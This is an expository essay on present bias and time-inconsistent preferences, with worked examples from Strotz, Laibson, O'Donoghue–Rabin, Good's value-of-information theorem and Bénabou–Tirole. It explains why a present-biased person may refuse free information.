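# Why a present-biased chooser may avoid information that its future selves would use

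## What does it mean for a person's successive selves to disagree?

A woman who saves a fixed sum every month has stopped checking her savings balance, although she can see it for free at any time. She expects that if the balance looked healthy, she would use it as a reason to skip a month when she was in town some Saturday.

Economists use the term strategic ignorance for declining free information in order to change what oneself or somebody else will later do. Learning a fact ordinarily can't hurt, because a person can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. Declining to learn it can make sense, though, when the person who decides whether to learn it and the person who will act on it want different things. Both can be the same individual at different dates, and they usually disagree because of present bias, the extra weight that people give to the present over all later dates. For example,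 a present-biased woman may want today to start saving next month, but when next month comes she will want to wait until the month after.

*Strategic self-ignorance* reports a similar refusal in an experiment with restaurant-style meals, where 58% of subjects chose to ignore free calorie information. In the study's model, the diners do this to keep an excuse to indulge now, whereas the saver is trying to prevent an indulgence later. In both cases a person's present and future interests conflict, and the theory of that conflict begins with how much weight people give to the present and the future.

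### How much a later payoff counts today

A discount function D(t) is the weight that a person puts today on a payoff t periods away, with D(0) = 1. Standard economics uses exponential discounting:

D(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1.

If δ is 0.9, then 9 dollars two periods away count today as 9 × 0.81, or 7.29 dollars. For two future dates a and b periods away, with b the later, the weight on the later date relative to the earlier one is δᵇ/δᵃ = δ^(b−a), which depends only on the gap between the dates. After k periods, the distances shrink to a − k and b − k, but the gap and the ratio stay the same. Someone who judges today that the later payoff is worth the wait will therefore keep that judgment until the earlier payoff is due. This property is called time consistency, and it means that a plan the person judges best today still looks best when the time comes, unless she learns something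 new.

Economists chose this function largely because it is easy to work with. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) note in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that Paul Samuelson, who first proposed it, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. The function is easier to justify for money, because anyone who can borrow and lend freely at interest rate i will trade sums across time at δ = 1/(1 + i).

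Psychologists who studied animals and people arrived at a different shape, steep at short delays and shallow at long ones. The simplest version of this hyperbolic discounting is

D(t) = 1/(1 + t),

which yields the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For two neighbouring dates, a and a + 1 periods away, the ratio of the later weight to the earlier is (1 + a)/(2 + a). At a distance of thirty days that comes to 31/32, so the extra day hardly matters. At a distance of one day it is 2/3, and once the earlier date has arrived it is 1/2. The later payoff loses ground to the earlier one purely because both have come closer. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the general form (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), whose discount rate at delay t is γ/(1 + αt) and so falls as t grows; setting α and γ to 1 recovers the simple version. Under exponential discounting the corresponding rate is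 log(1/δ) at every delay.

Hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, and most of the economic literature replaces them with quasi-hyperbolic or (β, δ) discounting, which is exponential discounting with every future payoff multiplied by a further factor β below 1. If uₜ is the payoff in period t, the value of the whole stream seen from period 0 is

U₀ = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Laibson plots the case β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The weights, starting with the present, are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so they drop sharply after the present and then decline only slightly. While two neighbouring dates both lie ahead, β multiplies both weights and cancels, so the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is δ. When the earlier date becomes today, β no longer multiplies its weight, and the ratio drops to βδ. A (β, δ) chooser therefore ranks future dates against each other exactly as an exponential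 discounter would, and changes her mind only when one of them becomes the present. A lower β means a stronger bias, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting.

The bias need not be large to matter. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to imagine choosing on February 1 between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Nearly everyone would take the seven hours. With δ = 1 the comparison on February 1 is 7β against 8β, and β drops out. On April 1 it is 7 against 8β, and any β below 7/8 is enough to make the person put the work off. (Some authors place the bias on the other side of the scale. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, multiply the present payoff by a factor b above 1, which describes the same preferences with b = 1/β.)

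Only exponential discounting keeps the ratio fixed, as Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the paper that opened the subject. His proof is in continuous time, but the argument is short in discrete time. Consistency requires that D(t + 1)/D(t) be the same number r at every distance t, since otherwise the relative weight of two dates would change as they drew near. Because D(0) = 1, D(1) = r, D(2) = r², and so on, giving D(t) = rᵗ, which is exponential discounting with discount factor r.

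The theorem concerns weights that depend on distance from the present. A weight tied to a calendar date doesn't make a person's successive selves disagree. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26, which may count for more because that day is his birthday. It will be his birthday however near it gets, so the extra weight gives him no reason to change his plans. But if the glass counts for more merely because September 26 is now tomorrow, he may no longer want to follow them.

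### A choice that reverses overnight

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of a man who weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, he knows that on Tuesday he will have to choose between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8 to him, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so he hopes he will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so he takes the 16.

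An exponential discounter facing the same choice prefers the 30 on Monday if 30δ² > 16δ. Dividing both sides by δ gives 30δ > 16, which is also his condition on Tuesday, so he has the same preference on both days whatever δ is.

| Weights | Monday: 16 on Tuesday | Monday: 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 at once | Tuesday: 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 | reverses |
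| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 15 | reverses |
| Exponential, δ = 2/3 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 16 | 20 | 30 on both days |
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 | 16 on both days |

Waiting is better if a payoff keeps at least 16/30, or about 0.53, of its value when delayed by a day. On Monday the hyperbolic man compares the two payoffs at a ratio of 2/3, like the patient exponential discounter in the third row, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday he compares them at 1/2, like the impatient one in the fourth row, so he takes the 16. His selves disagree because the ratio changes, not simply because he is impatient. The man in the fourth row is impatient too, but his selves agree because he already intends on Monday to take the 16.

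Whether the hyperbolic man's Monday and Tuesday preferences conflict depends on the amounts. If the later payment stays at 30 and the Tuesday payment is x, on Monday he prefers to wait when x/2 < 10, that is, when x is below 20. On Tuesday he prefers to wait only when x is below 15. His preferences therefore agree when x is below 15 or above 20, but between 15 and 20 he prefers on Monday to wait and on Tuesday to take the money. For an exponential discounter, both thresholds are 30δ, so there is no such interval.

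He learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday. The amounts are the ones he expected, and he calculates correctly on both days. Strotz insisted that a person can abandon a plan even when every expectation behind it has come true.

### From a reversal to a game

On Monday the man can form a view about Tuesday's choice, but he will make that choice on Tuesday, with the ranking he has then. We can call the Monday chooser Self 0 and the Tuesday chooser Self 1, and treat them as separate players. Anything Self 0 does that bears on Tuesday is then a move made in anticipation of Self 1's reply, so game theory is the natural tool for studying it.

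Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the oldest decides how to divide an estate's yearly proceeds. Each brother cares about all of them to some degree, and every year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The head of the family may tie up the estate in a trust, or he may give his favourites extra while he can, knowing that they will soon be out of favour.

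The (β, δ) formula came from a model of actual families. Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968) studied how much each generation saves for its successors. In the special case they called "perfect altruism", as quoted in *Perfect and total altruism* (2008), each generation weighs its own consumption against the next generation's just as it weighs any future generation's against the one after. This is β = 1 in the notation used here. When β is below 1, a generation still wants its descendants to treat one another this way, but gives its own consumption extra weight. Laibson applied the same function to one person's life. He treats a consumer who lives for T periods as T players, each of whom controls consumption in her own period and looks ahead to what the later ones will do. Economists call this an intrapersonal game.

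Talk of "selves" is a modelling device and makes no claim about personal identity. Kleinberg and colleagues call it a metaphor, in which the self of one period reasons about what to do and then hands control to the self of the next. The mathematics requires only a list of dates, a ranking of outcomes at each date, and a rule about who decides what, so a reader can accept it while believing that someone is the same person on Monday and Tuesday in every sense that matters.

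Dividing a person into successive selves is also optional. Gul and Pesendorfer, building on their earlier analysis of self-control, explain the same experimental reversals with dynamically consistent preferences, so a reversal in the laboratory does not by itself prove that people contain rival decision-makers. The language of selves is useful here because it separates the question of who decides whether to get a piece of information from the question of who decides what to do with it, which ordinary speech treats as one.

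### Ignoring the conflict, binding oneself, planning around it

Strotz described three ways a person can live with such preferences. Suppose someone offers the hyperbolic discounter an immediate 9 on Monday if he gives up Tuesday's choice.

If he does not recognise the conflict, he turns the offer down because he expects to collect 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, that 30 is worth 10 to him and the offer is worth 9. But on Tuesday he takes the 16, which was worth only 8 to him on Monday. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift; the modern word is naive. A naive agent has present bias but expects its later selves to follow today's plan.

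If he does recognise it, he may look for a way to bind himself, which Strotz called precommitment. An arrangement that withheld the 16 on Tuesday would raise the value of his prospects on Monday from 8 to 10, so if he had no other offer he would pay up to 2 for it. Such an arrangement is a commitment device, meaning anything that removes a later self's options or makes them harder or more expensive to choose. Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast. It also describes Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and Strotz's own decision to draw his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest. Laibson extended the list to any asset that is slow or expensive to sell, such as a house or a pension. By his count such assets made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held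 at the end of 1994, though he allows that people have other reasons for owning them. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because someone who does not know what next year will bring will also pay to keep options open.

If the man cannot bind his later selves, or binding them is not worthwhile, he is left with consistent planning, which means ruling out every plan that a later self would abandon and choosing the best of the rest. A later self would abandon the plan to wait for 30 on Wednesday, so he compares 9 now with a prospect worth 8 and takes the 9.

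An agent that foresees its later present bias is called sophisticated, whether it binds itself or plans around the bias. Without commitment, it follows an intrapersonal equilibrium, which *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) defines for decisions at separate dates. A strategy specifies an action for every date and every situation that could arise. It is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, at each date, the specified action is best for that date's self, given that all later selves will follow the strategy. With a finite number of dates, one can find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last.

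An example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows the procedure. Someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss the film showing that day. The films get better, so she would give up 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility, depending on the Saturday. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

- On the fourth Saturday she has no choice left and writes it.
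- On the third she compares a cost of 8 now with 13/2 = 6.5 for leaving it to the fourth, and would wait.
- On the second she knows that waiting means the fourth Saturday. She compares 5 with 6.5 and writes the report.
- On the first she knows that her next self will do it. She compares 3 with 5/2 = 2.5 and goes to the cinema.

The sophisticated agent therefore writes on the second Saturday and misses a film worth 5. An exponential discounter with the same δ writes on the first Saturday and misses a film worth 3. The naive agent compares 3 with 5/2 = 2.5 on the first Saturday and waits, then compares 5 with 8/2 = 4 on the second and waits again. Each time she is sure she will write the next week, and she ends up missing the best film, worth 13.

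Foresight can leave a present-biased agent worse off. Suppose the films are instead rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the agent has a ticket for only one. A sophisticated agent works out that she would take the 8 on the third Saturday (against 13/2), and so would take the 5 on the second (against 8/2). She therefore takes the 3 on the first (against 5/2), which is the worst film of the four. A naive agent waits because she wrongly believes she will hold out for the 13, and she ends up with the 8. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same contrast between costs and rewards in arbitrary multi-step tasks. When the agents are minimizing costs, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When they are collecting rewards, the ranking reverses, and the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of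 the best total.

Most people are presumably somewhere between the two types. In a set of lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) analyzes an agent who knows she will be biased but overestimates her future β as β̂. Her behavior doesn't always fall between that of the two types. In the report example, with a true β of 1/2, someone who believes her future β will be 0.62 writes the report on the first Saturday, earlier than the fully sophisticated agent. She wrongly expects that if she waits, she will write it on the third Saturday, which counts as 8/2 = 4 to her now, more than the 3 for writing it immediately.

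To have the saver's motive for avoiding information, a person must foresee, at least in part, what her later self would do with it. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar point about options. Only sophisticated people want fewer of them, because a naive person never worries that tomorrow's self will pick the wrong one. A naive saver likewise has no reason of this kind to avoid her balance, since she expects to pay in next month whatever the figure is. Looking away changes only what the saver's later self will know when she decides. It does not quite match any of Strotz's remedies, because she still has her money, her bank card and her free Saturday, and faces no penalty if she skips a month.

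## Why would an exponential discounter accept free information?

An applicant can spend Tuesday writing a job application, and the effort lowers her utility by 30 units. If the post is still open, she will get an interview on Wednesday that is worth 50 units to her. If the firm has already filled it, she gets nothing. On Monday she thinks the two cases are equally likely. For simplicity, let δ = 1, so that an exponential discounter gives Tuesday and Wednesday the same weight.

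If she learns nothing more, applying is worth 25 − 30 = −5 on average, so she doesn't apply and gets 0. If a free phone call would settle the question before she starts, she will apply only when the post is open, which happens half the time and leaves her 20 better off. The call raises her expected payoff from 0 to 10. That difference is the value of information: the expected payoff with a signal minus the expected payoff without it, judged by the self that decides whether to get it. (The payoffs, though not the dates, come from Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023).)

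### Why a free signal cannot lower the expected payoff

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that, under ordinary expected utility theory, the value of free information is never negative. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024) goes through the proof line by line in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

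Let P(i) be the agent's probability for state i, P(k | i) the chance of getting result k in that state, and u(i, j) the payoff from act j in it. Define

g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff from act j once the agent knows k. Without the signal, she has to pick one act for all results and can expect

maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

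With the signal, she can pick a different act after each result and can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

An exponential discounter's expected utility is at least as high with free information as without it, because she could always choose the same act whatever she learns. It is strictly higher unless a single act is best in every case.

Janina Hosiasson published an argument similar to Good's, about repeated bets, in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey plotted the payoff from the best act against the agent's probability. For the applicant, the line is flat at 0 until her probability that the post is open reaches 3/5, where the expected benefit of 50 × 3/5 equals the effort of 30, and then it slopes upwards. A signal may move her probability up or down, but the average of its possible new values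 equals its current value. Because the line bends only upwards, its average height over those new values is at least its height at the current value.

Skyrms shows that this argument works however the agent learns, as long as her present probability equals her expectation of her later one. The theorem therefore also covers insights that she could not put into words or that she reaches just by thinking.

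### When one signal is more informative than another

Suppose the applicant has a friend at the firm who will give one of three answers. If the firm has filled the post, he will say "gone" with probability 8/12, "perhaps" with probability 3/12 and "probably open" with probability 1/12. If the post is open, he will say "perhaps" with probability 5/12 and "probably open" with probability 7/12. She considers the three answers equally likely. Her probability that the post is open becomes 0 if he says "gone", 5/8 if he says "perhaps" and 7/8 if he says "probably open".

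A vaguer friend knows the same things but says only "gone" or "not gone", so he uses one answer where the first friend would use two. After "not gone", her probability is 3/4. Anyone who heard the first friend could work out what the vaguer friend would say without knowing anything else about the post, but nobody could do the reverse. In the statistician David Blackwell's terms, the vaguer answers are a garbling of the fuller ones, and the fuller ones are more informative.

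Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is more informative than another in this sense exactly when every Bayesian who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with it, whatever decision she faces. Our applicant does equally well with either friend, because she applies unless she hears "gone" and her expected payoff is 5 in both cases. If the application took 35 units of effort, she would want to apply only at a probability above 0.7. The first friend's information would then be worth about 2.9 to her and the vaguer friend's about 1.7.

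Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. A third friend might be certain only when the post is open, while the vaguer friend is certain only when it is gone. Which friend an applicant should ask depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

### What has to be true of the agent

Good's result depends on several conditions. The signal must be free, and getting it must not change the facts it reports. Skyrms illustrates this second condition with a film scene in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, makes sure it is dry by lighting it. The agent must update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and she must neither like nor dislike knowing in itself. Other people must not change their behaviour because she has the signal. Finally, whoever acts on the signal must rank the outcomes in the same way as the self that decides whether to get it.

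Whitmeyer examines what happens when the agent doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a signal should raise the applicant's probability from 1/2 to 9/16, but she overreacts and raises it to 5/8. She then applies when she shouldn't, loses about 1.9 on average, and would have done better without the signal. Now suppose she underreacts, moving only halfway from her old probability to the correct one. This can never leave her worse off than no information would, but it can make more information worse than less. If she hears "perhaps" from the first friend, she moves to 9/16 instead of 5/8 and fails to apply. Her expected payoff with him is about 4.6. With the vaguer friend it is 5, because after "not gone" she still moves far enough to apply. Whitmeyer considers all rules that distort the Bayesian probability in the same way whichever signal produced it. If her choices are judged by the correct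 probabilities, Bayes' rule is the only such rule under which more information never hurts in any decision and always helps in some.

An exponential discounter who meets the condition on rankings but fails one of the other conditions may refuse free information for reasons unrelated to time. She may dread bad news, so that the knowledge itself is unpleasant however patient she is. Other people may also respond to the information in ways that hurt her. Public information can even hurt everyone, a point that goes back to Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work. If all the householders in a town learned whose house would burn down, they could no longer insure one another.

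Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of betting on unknown odds, is a more disputed reason to refuse free information. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, describes an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red and yellow in unknown proportions. A woman prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which she knows covers 80 balls, to a bet on "black or yellow". Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red, with unknown odds, and black. If she would choose black, then accepting the information would in effect give her the "black or yellow" bet, which she likes less now, so she declines it. (If she would choose red, another pair of bets creates the same problem.)

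Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies that this calculation judges both options by the beliefs she would hold if she declined the information. Agreeing to learn something changes what she expects to know later, and in his model that can change her present beliefs too. He proves that an agent who is consistent over the contingencies she actually has in mind will turn information down only if accepting it means giving up other information she expected to receive, which would mean that the information she refuses isn't free.

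### Whether the later self wants the same thing

Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that she will choose the best act after seeing the result. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the act with the lowest expected payoff. Such a person would be better off staying ignorant. A present-biased person is a much milder case, but she too may draw the right conclusion on Tuesday and then make a choice that is wrong by her Monday preferences.

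Under exponential discounting, Self 0 values each act on Tuesday at δ times what Self 1 does, so both rank the acts the same way. Whatever the signal shows, Self 1 will choose what Self 0 would have chosen with the same knowledge. Good's theorem therefore applies, and Self 0 expects to do at least as well with the free information as without it. With present bias, β stops applying to Tuesday's payoffs once Tuesday arrives, so the two selves may rank the acts differently.

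Suppose the applicant has β = 0.85. On Monday both the effort and the interview are in the future, and she wants to apply if the probability that the post is open is above 3/5, as an exponential discounter would. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so she compares 30 with 42.5 (0.85 × 50) times the probability, and applies only if the probability is above about 0.71. The table leaves out the factor of 0.85 that multiplies everything on Monday.

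| What she hears | Probability that the post is open | Value of applying, seen from Monday | Tuesday's choice, β = 1 | Tuesday's choice, β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gone" | 0 | −30 | does not apply | does not apply |
| "Perhaps" | 5/8 | 1.25 | applies | does not apply |
| "Probably open" | 7/8 | 13.75 | applies | applies |
| "Not gone" (vaguer friend) | 3/4 | 7.5 | applies | applies |

She makes the same choices as the applicant who underreacts, although she makes no mistake about the probabilities. So on Monday she prefers the vaguer friend, who is worth 5 to her, to the more informative one, who is worth 4.6.

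She can also be worse off with information than with none, which can't happen to someone who merely underreacts. Suppose she has already heard "not gone" and would apply on Tuesday if she learned nothing more. She could ask a free follow-up question, and the answer would be "perhaps" or "probably open" with equal probability. Asking would lower the value of her prospects from 7.5 to about 6.9, because she would then apply only half the time. If she foresees her own behaviour on Tuesday, she won't ask. An exponential discounter would apply after either answer, so the question would neither help nor harm her.

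An exponential discounter accepts free information because her two selves agree about the acts in question. Exponential discounting with an unchanging δ is one way to get that agreement, but a present-biased applicant would have it too if the effort and the interview both fell on Wednesday. Self 1 would multiply both by β and would apply above 3/5, as Self 0 wants. Two selves can also disagree even though each discounts exponentially. An applicant whose δ is 1 on Monday but 0.85 on Tuesday will make the same choices as the present-biased applicant in the table, and she has the same reason on Monday to avoid the follow-up question.

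### Does every disagreement give a reason to refuse?

An agent will accept free information if its selves agree and the other conditions hold. Conversely, if an agent would accept free information in every decision it might face, its selves must agree. Suppose Self 0 prefers act f to act g in some state, and Self 1 prefers g. Add a second state in which both selves think f is so much better that an uninformed Self 1 will choose f, which is what Self 0 wants in both states. A free signal that reveals the state would let Self 1 switch to g in the first state and would change nothing in the second. Self 0 would be worse off with the signal, so it will decline it. In the applicant's case, "perhaps" and "probably open" correspond to these two states.

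Galanis proves an equivalence of this kind for choice under uncertainty. Dynamic consistency here means that an agent's rankings agree before and after she learns something, and he divides it into two halves. Suppose two acts have the same payoffs unless event E occurs. The forward half requires that if she prefers the first act before learning that E has occurred, she still prefers it afterwards. The backward half requires that if she prefers the first act after learning that E has occurred, she already preferred it before. Galanis shows that an agent always wants more information if and only if the backward half holds. He assumes that her preferences are convex, which roughly means that she doesn't mind mixing acts she likes, and that having already chosen an act never makes it less attractive to her. His theorem doesn't cover the applicant directly, because his agents change their rankings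 when they learn something, whereas a present-biased agent changes hers when a date arrives. In both settings, though, an agent refuses information because she expects it to lead to a choice that she opposes now.

Dynamic consistency alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will always prefer more informative signals. In *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000) give necessary and sufficient conditions for a dynamically consistent agent to do so. These conditions don't imply the independence axiom, on which expected utility theory rests, so an agent can welcome all free information without being the kind of expected utility maximizer Good had in mind.

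One can also infer an agent's disagreements with her future self from the information she refuses. Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, studies a sender who ranks signals knowing that a receiver will use them to choose an act that affects both. The sender foresees what the receiver will do, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule, but they may have different utility functions or different initial beliefs. They may also be the same person at two dates, in which case present bias can be modeled as a difference between their utility functions.

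Jakobsen proves that an observer who knows how the sender ranks signals for every set of acts the receiver might face can identify both parties' tastes and beliefs, and whether they share the same beliefs and utility function. The applicant might instead avoid the follow-up question because she thinks on Monday that she will be too gloomy about the odds on Tuesday. A single refusal would look the same in either case, so an observer would need to see which signals she accepts and refuses across many decisions to tell the two reasons apart.

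## When does information cost the present self more than it is worth?

The follow-up question could only hurt the applicant, because neither answer would have told her that applying was a waste of effort. Most information can also help. It may save a person from working on something hopeless, or it may discourage her from something that Self 0 still considers worthwhile, and Self 0 should want it only if the first effect is larger. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) make this comparison in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* for someone deciding whether to put effort into a project. They build on Carrillo and Mariotti's earlier proof that a less informative signal can leave a time-inconsistent person's present self better off.

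### Two thresholds for one decision

The model has three dates. Suppose a woman is thinking about writing a novel next year. This year is date 0, the year of writing is date 1, and at date 2 a publisher will accept or reject the book. Writing it lowers her utility by c. If the publisher accepts, which happens with probability θ, she gets a benefit V, and otherwise she gets nothing. She doesn't know θ, but a friend who edits fiction has offered to read her short stories this year and tell her its exact value.

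At date 1 the effort is immediate and the benefit is one period away, so writing is worth

−c + βδθV.

Self 1 therefore writes if θ is above c/(βδV). At date 0 the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, and β multiplies both:

βδ(−c + δθV).

Self 0 therefore wants her to write if θ is above c/(δV), which is lower than her own threshold whenever β is below 1. With c = 30, V = 50, δ = 1 and β = 0.85, the applicant's thresholds are 3/5 for self 0 and about 0.71 for the self who would write.

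When θ lies between the two thresholds, Self 0 wants one action and an informed Self 1 would take another. If the friend reports a θ in this disagreement range, Self 1 will give up a novel that Self 0 wants her to write. For an exponential discounter, the two thresholds are equal, so the range is empty.

If the woman turns down the offer, Self 1 writes if her average estimate of θ is above c/(βδV). Nothing else about her beliefs matters then, because Bénabou and Tirole assume that she is risk-neutral. She might be unsure how much work the novel will take or how much a publisher would pay for it, instead of how talented she is. The argument needs only some uncertainty about how the long-term return compares with the effort.

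### The gain and the loss

Suppose her average estimate is high enough that an uninformed Self 1 would write the novel. The friend's verdict then changes her choice only if θ turns out to be below c/(βδV), in which case she gives it up.

If θ is below c/(δV), Self 0 agrees that she should give it up. The verdict saves her c − δθV, the amount by which the effort exceeds the expected benefit. If f(θ) is the probability density that she assigns to each value of θ, the average saving is

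G = ∫ (c − δθV) f(θ) dθ, for θ from 0 to c/(δV).

If θ is in the disagreement range, Self 0 loses a novel whose expected benefit exceeds the effort. The average loss is

L = ∫ (δθV − c) f(θ) dθ, for θ from c/(δV) to c/(βδV).

The value of information to Self 0 is βδ(G − L). Good's theorem is the special case with β = 1, where L is zero and the value can't be negative.

Bénabou and Tirole describe G as protection against overconfidence, meaning starting or continuing a project that isn't worth the effort. They describe L as the harm from losing confidence that would have kept Self 1 at work. Someone who stays ignorant gives up G to avoid L. She will sometimes persist when even Self 0 would want her to stop, and Bénabou and Tirole note in *Mindful Economics* (2016) that she may attempt a task that is infeasible or even dangerous for her.

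For example, let c = 1, V = 10, δ = 1 and β = 0.4, and suppose the woman thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As in the applicant's table, the figures leave out the β that multiplies all of Self 0's payoffs.

Self 0 wants her to write the novel if θ is above 1/10 = 0.1, but Self 1 writes it only if θ is above 1/(0.4 × 10) = 0.25. If the friend reports that θ is 0.2, the novel is worth 2 − 1 = 1 seen from date 0, but only 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 at date 1, so she doesn't write it.

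- The saving from giving up a hopeless novel is 1 when θ is 0, and falls in a straight line to 0 when θ is 0.1. The gain is the area of that triangle, ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.
- The loss from giving up a worthwhile novel is 0 when θ is 0.1, and rises in a straight line to 1.5 when θ is 0.25. The average loss is ½ × 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.1125.

The value of information is 0.05 − 0.1125 = −0.0625. Without the verdict, she writes regardless of θ and expects 10 × ½ − 1 = 4. With it, she expects 3.9375. An exponential discounter would also expect 4 without the verdict, but 4.05 with it.

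We get the same figure by averaging over all the novels she would give up. θ has a one-in-four chance of being below 0.25, and it averages 0.125 in those cases, so these novels are worth 0.25 each on average. Multiplying by the one-in-four chance gives an expected loss of 0.0625. So if an uninformed Self 1 would work, Self 0 should refuse the information exactly when the projects that an informed Self 1 would drop are worth doing on average.

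The woman's reason for refusing is weak, since 0.0625 is less than 2% of what she expects from the novel. She would probably accept if she were even slightly curious, or if her friend's comments would also help her write a better book.

### Why a stronger bias can make information welcome

If β is lower, Self 1 has a higher threshold and, when informed, will give up more of the novels worth writing. But if β is low enough, she won't write unless somebody encourages her, so staying uninformed no longer prevents her from giving up those novels. The table shows what happens when only β changes.

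| β | Self 1's threshold for θ | Self 0's payoff without information | Self 0's payoff with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 4 | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.94 | −0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 | 3.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She refuses the information only if β is between 0.2 and 0.5. The upper limit comes from comparing the gain and loss triangles. They have the same slope, so the one with the longer base is larger. The gain's base runs from 0 to 0.1 and the loss's from 0.1 to 0.1/β, so the loss is larger when 0.1/β is above 0.2, which means β is below 0.5.

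The lower limit comes from her average estimate of 0.5. When β is below 0.2, Self 1's threshold is above 0.5, so she doesn't write without the verdict. The verdict can then only help Self 0, because it leads Self 1 to write if θ is high enough and otherwise changes nothing. As β falls past 0.2, the value of information jumps from about −0.75 to about 3.25, because Self 0's payoff without the verdict drops from 4 to 0 while her payoff with it hardly changes.

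Bénabou and Tirole compare people in this position to gamblers who can be saved only by a lucky win. Such people will seek out feedback, and choose tasks and company that might restore their confidence. Bénabou and Tirole also state that information becomes more valuable to these people as β falls further, but the paper's formula implies the opposite. When β is below 0.2, the value of the information is the average of δθV − c over the values of θ that would persuade Self 1 to write, and a lower β leaves fewer of these. At β = 0.1, even certainty of acceptance wouldn't make the effort worthwhile to Self 1, so the verdict is worthless.

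The limits depend on the project and on what the woman believes about it. If she still thinks every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the upper limit stays at 0.5 for any c and V, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion, but the lower limit is 2c/(δV). If the effort were 2.5 instead of 1, both limits would be 0.5, and no present-biased person would have a reason to refuse the information.

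Under a different belief, even a mild bias can justify refusing the information. Suppose she is sure that θ is at least 0.1 and thinks all values from 0.1 to 1 are equally likely. No verdict could then save her from a hopeless novel, so the gain is zero. With β = 0.7, the information would lower her expected payoff of 4.5 by about 0.01, so refusing it prevents only a tiny harm.

### What the argument needs

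The effort and the benefit must come at different times, as they do for the applicant, because otherwise the two selves agree. If the pleasant part came first and the unpleasant part later, as with spending on credit, Self 1 would be too willing to act instead of too reluctant. Self 0 would then worry about news that made the unpleasant part look small.

An uninformed Self 1 must also be willing to do what Self 0 wants. In the example, she is willing for any β above 0.2. Otherwise, telling her more cannot make Self 0 worse off.

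Finally, the signal must be able to leave Self 1 with an estimate in the disagreement range. Suppose the friend will say only whether θ is above or below 0.1. If the answer is "above", the woman's average estimate rises to 0.55, far above 0.25, so she writes. If it is "below", she gives up a novel that Self 0 doesn't want either. The answer is worth 0.05 to her even with β = 0.4, as much as an exponential discounter would get from the exact figure. She would refuse only the extra detail in the exact figure.

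To refuse the information, self 0 also has to foresee the problem. A naive woman with β = 0.4 expects to write whenever θ is above 0.1. She values the friend's verdict at 0.05 and accepts it, but on average it leaves her 0.0625 worse off. Partial foresight may not be enough. If she instead believes her future β will be 0.6, she expects a threshold of about 0.17 and a net gain of 0.03, so she still accepts.

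The novelist is avoiding bad news, whereas the saver who stopped checking her balance was avoiding good news. Bénabou and Tirole attribute the difference to whether ability and effort are complements or substitutes. They are complements when effort pays off more for an able person, as it does for the novelist. They are often substitutes when the reward is only for passing, because an able person may pass without trying.

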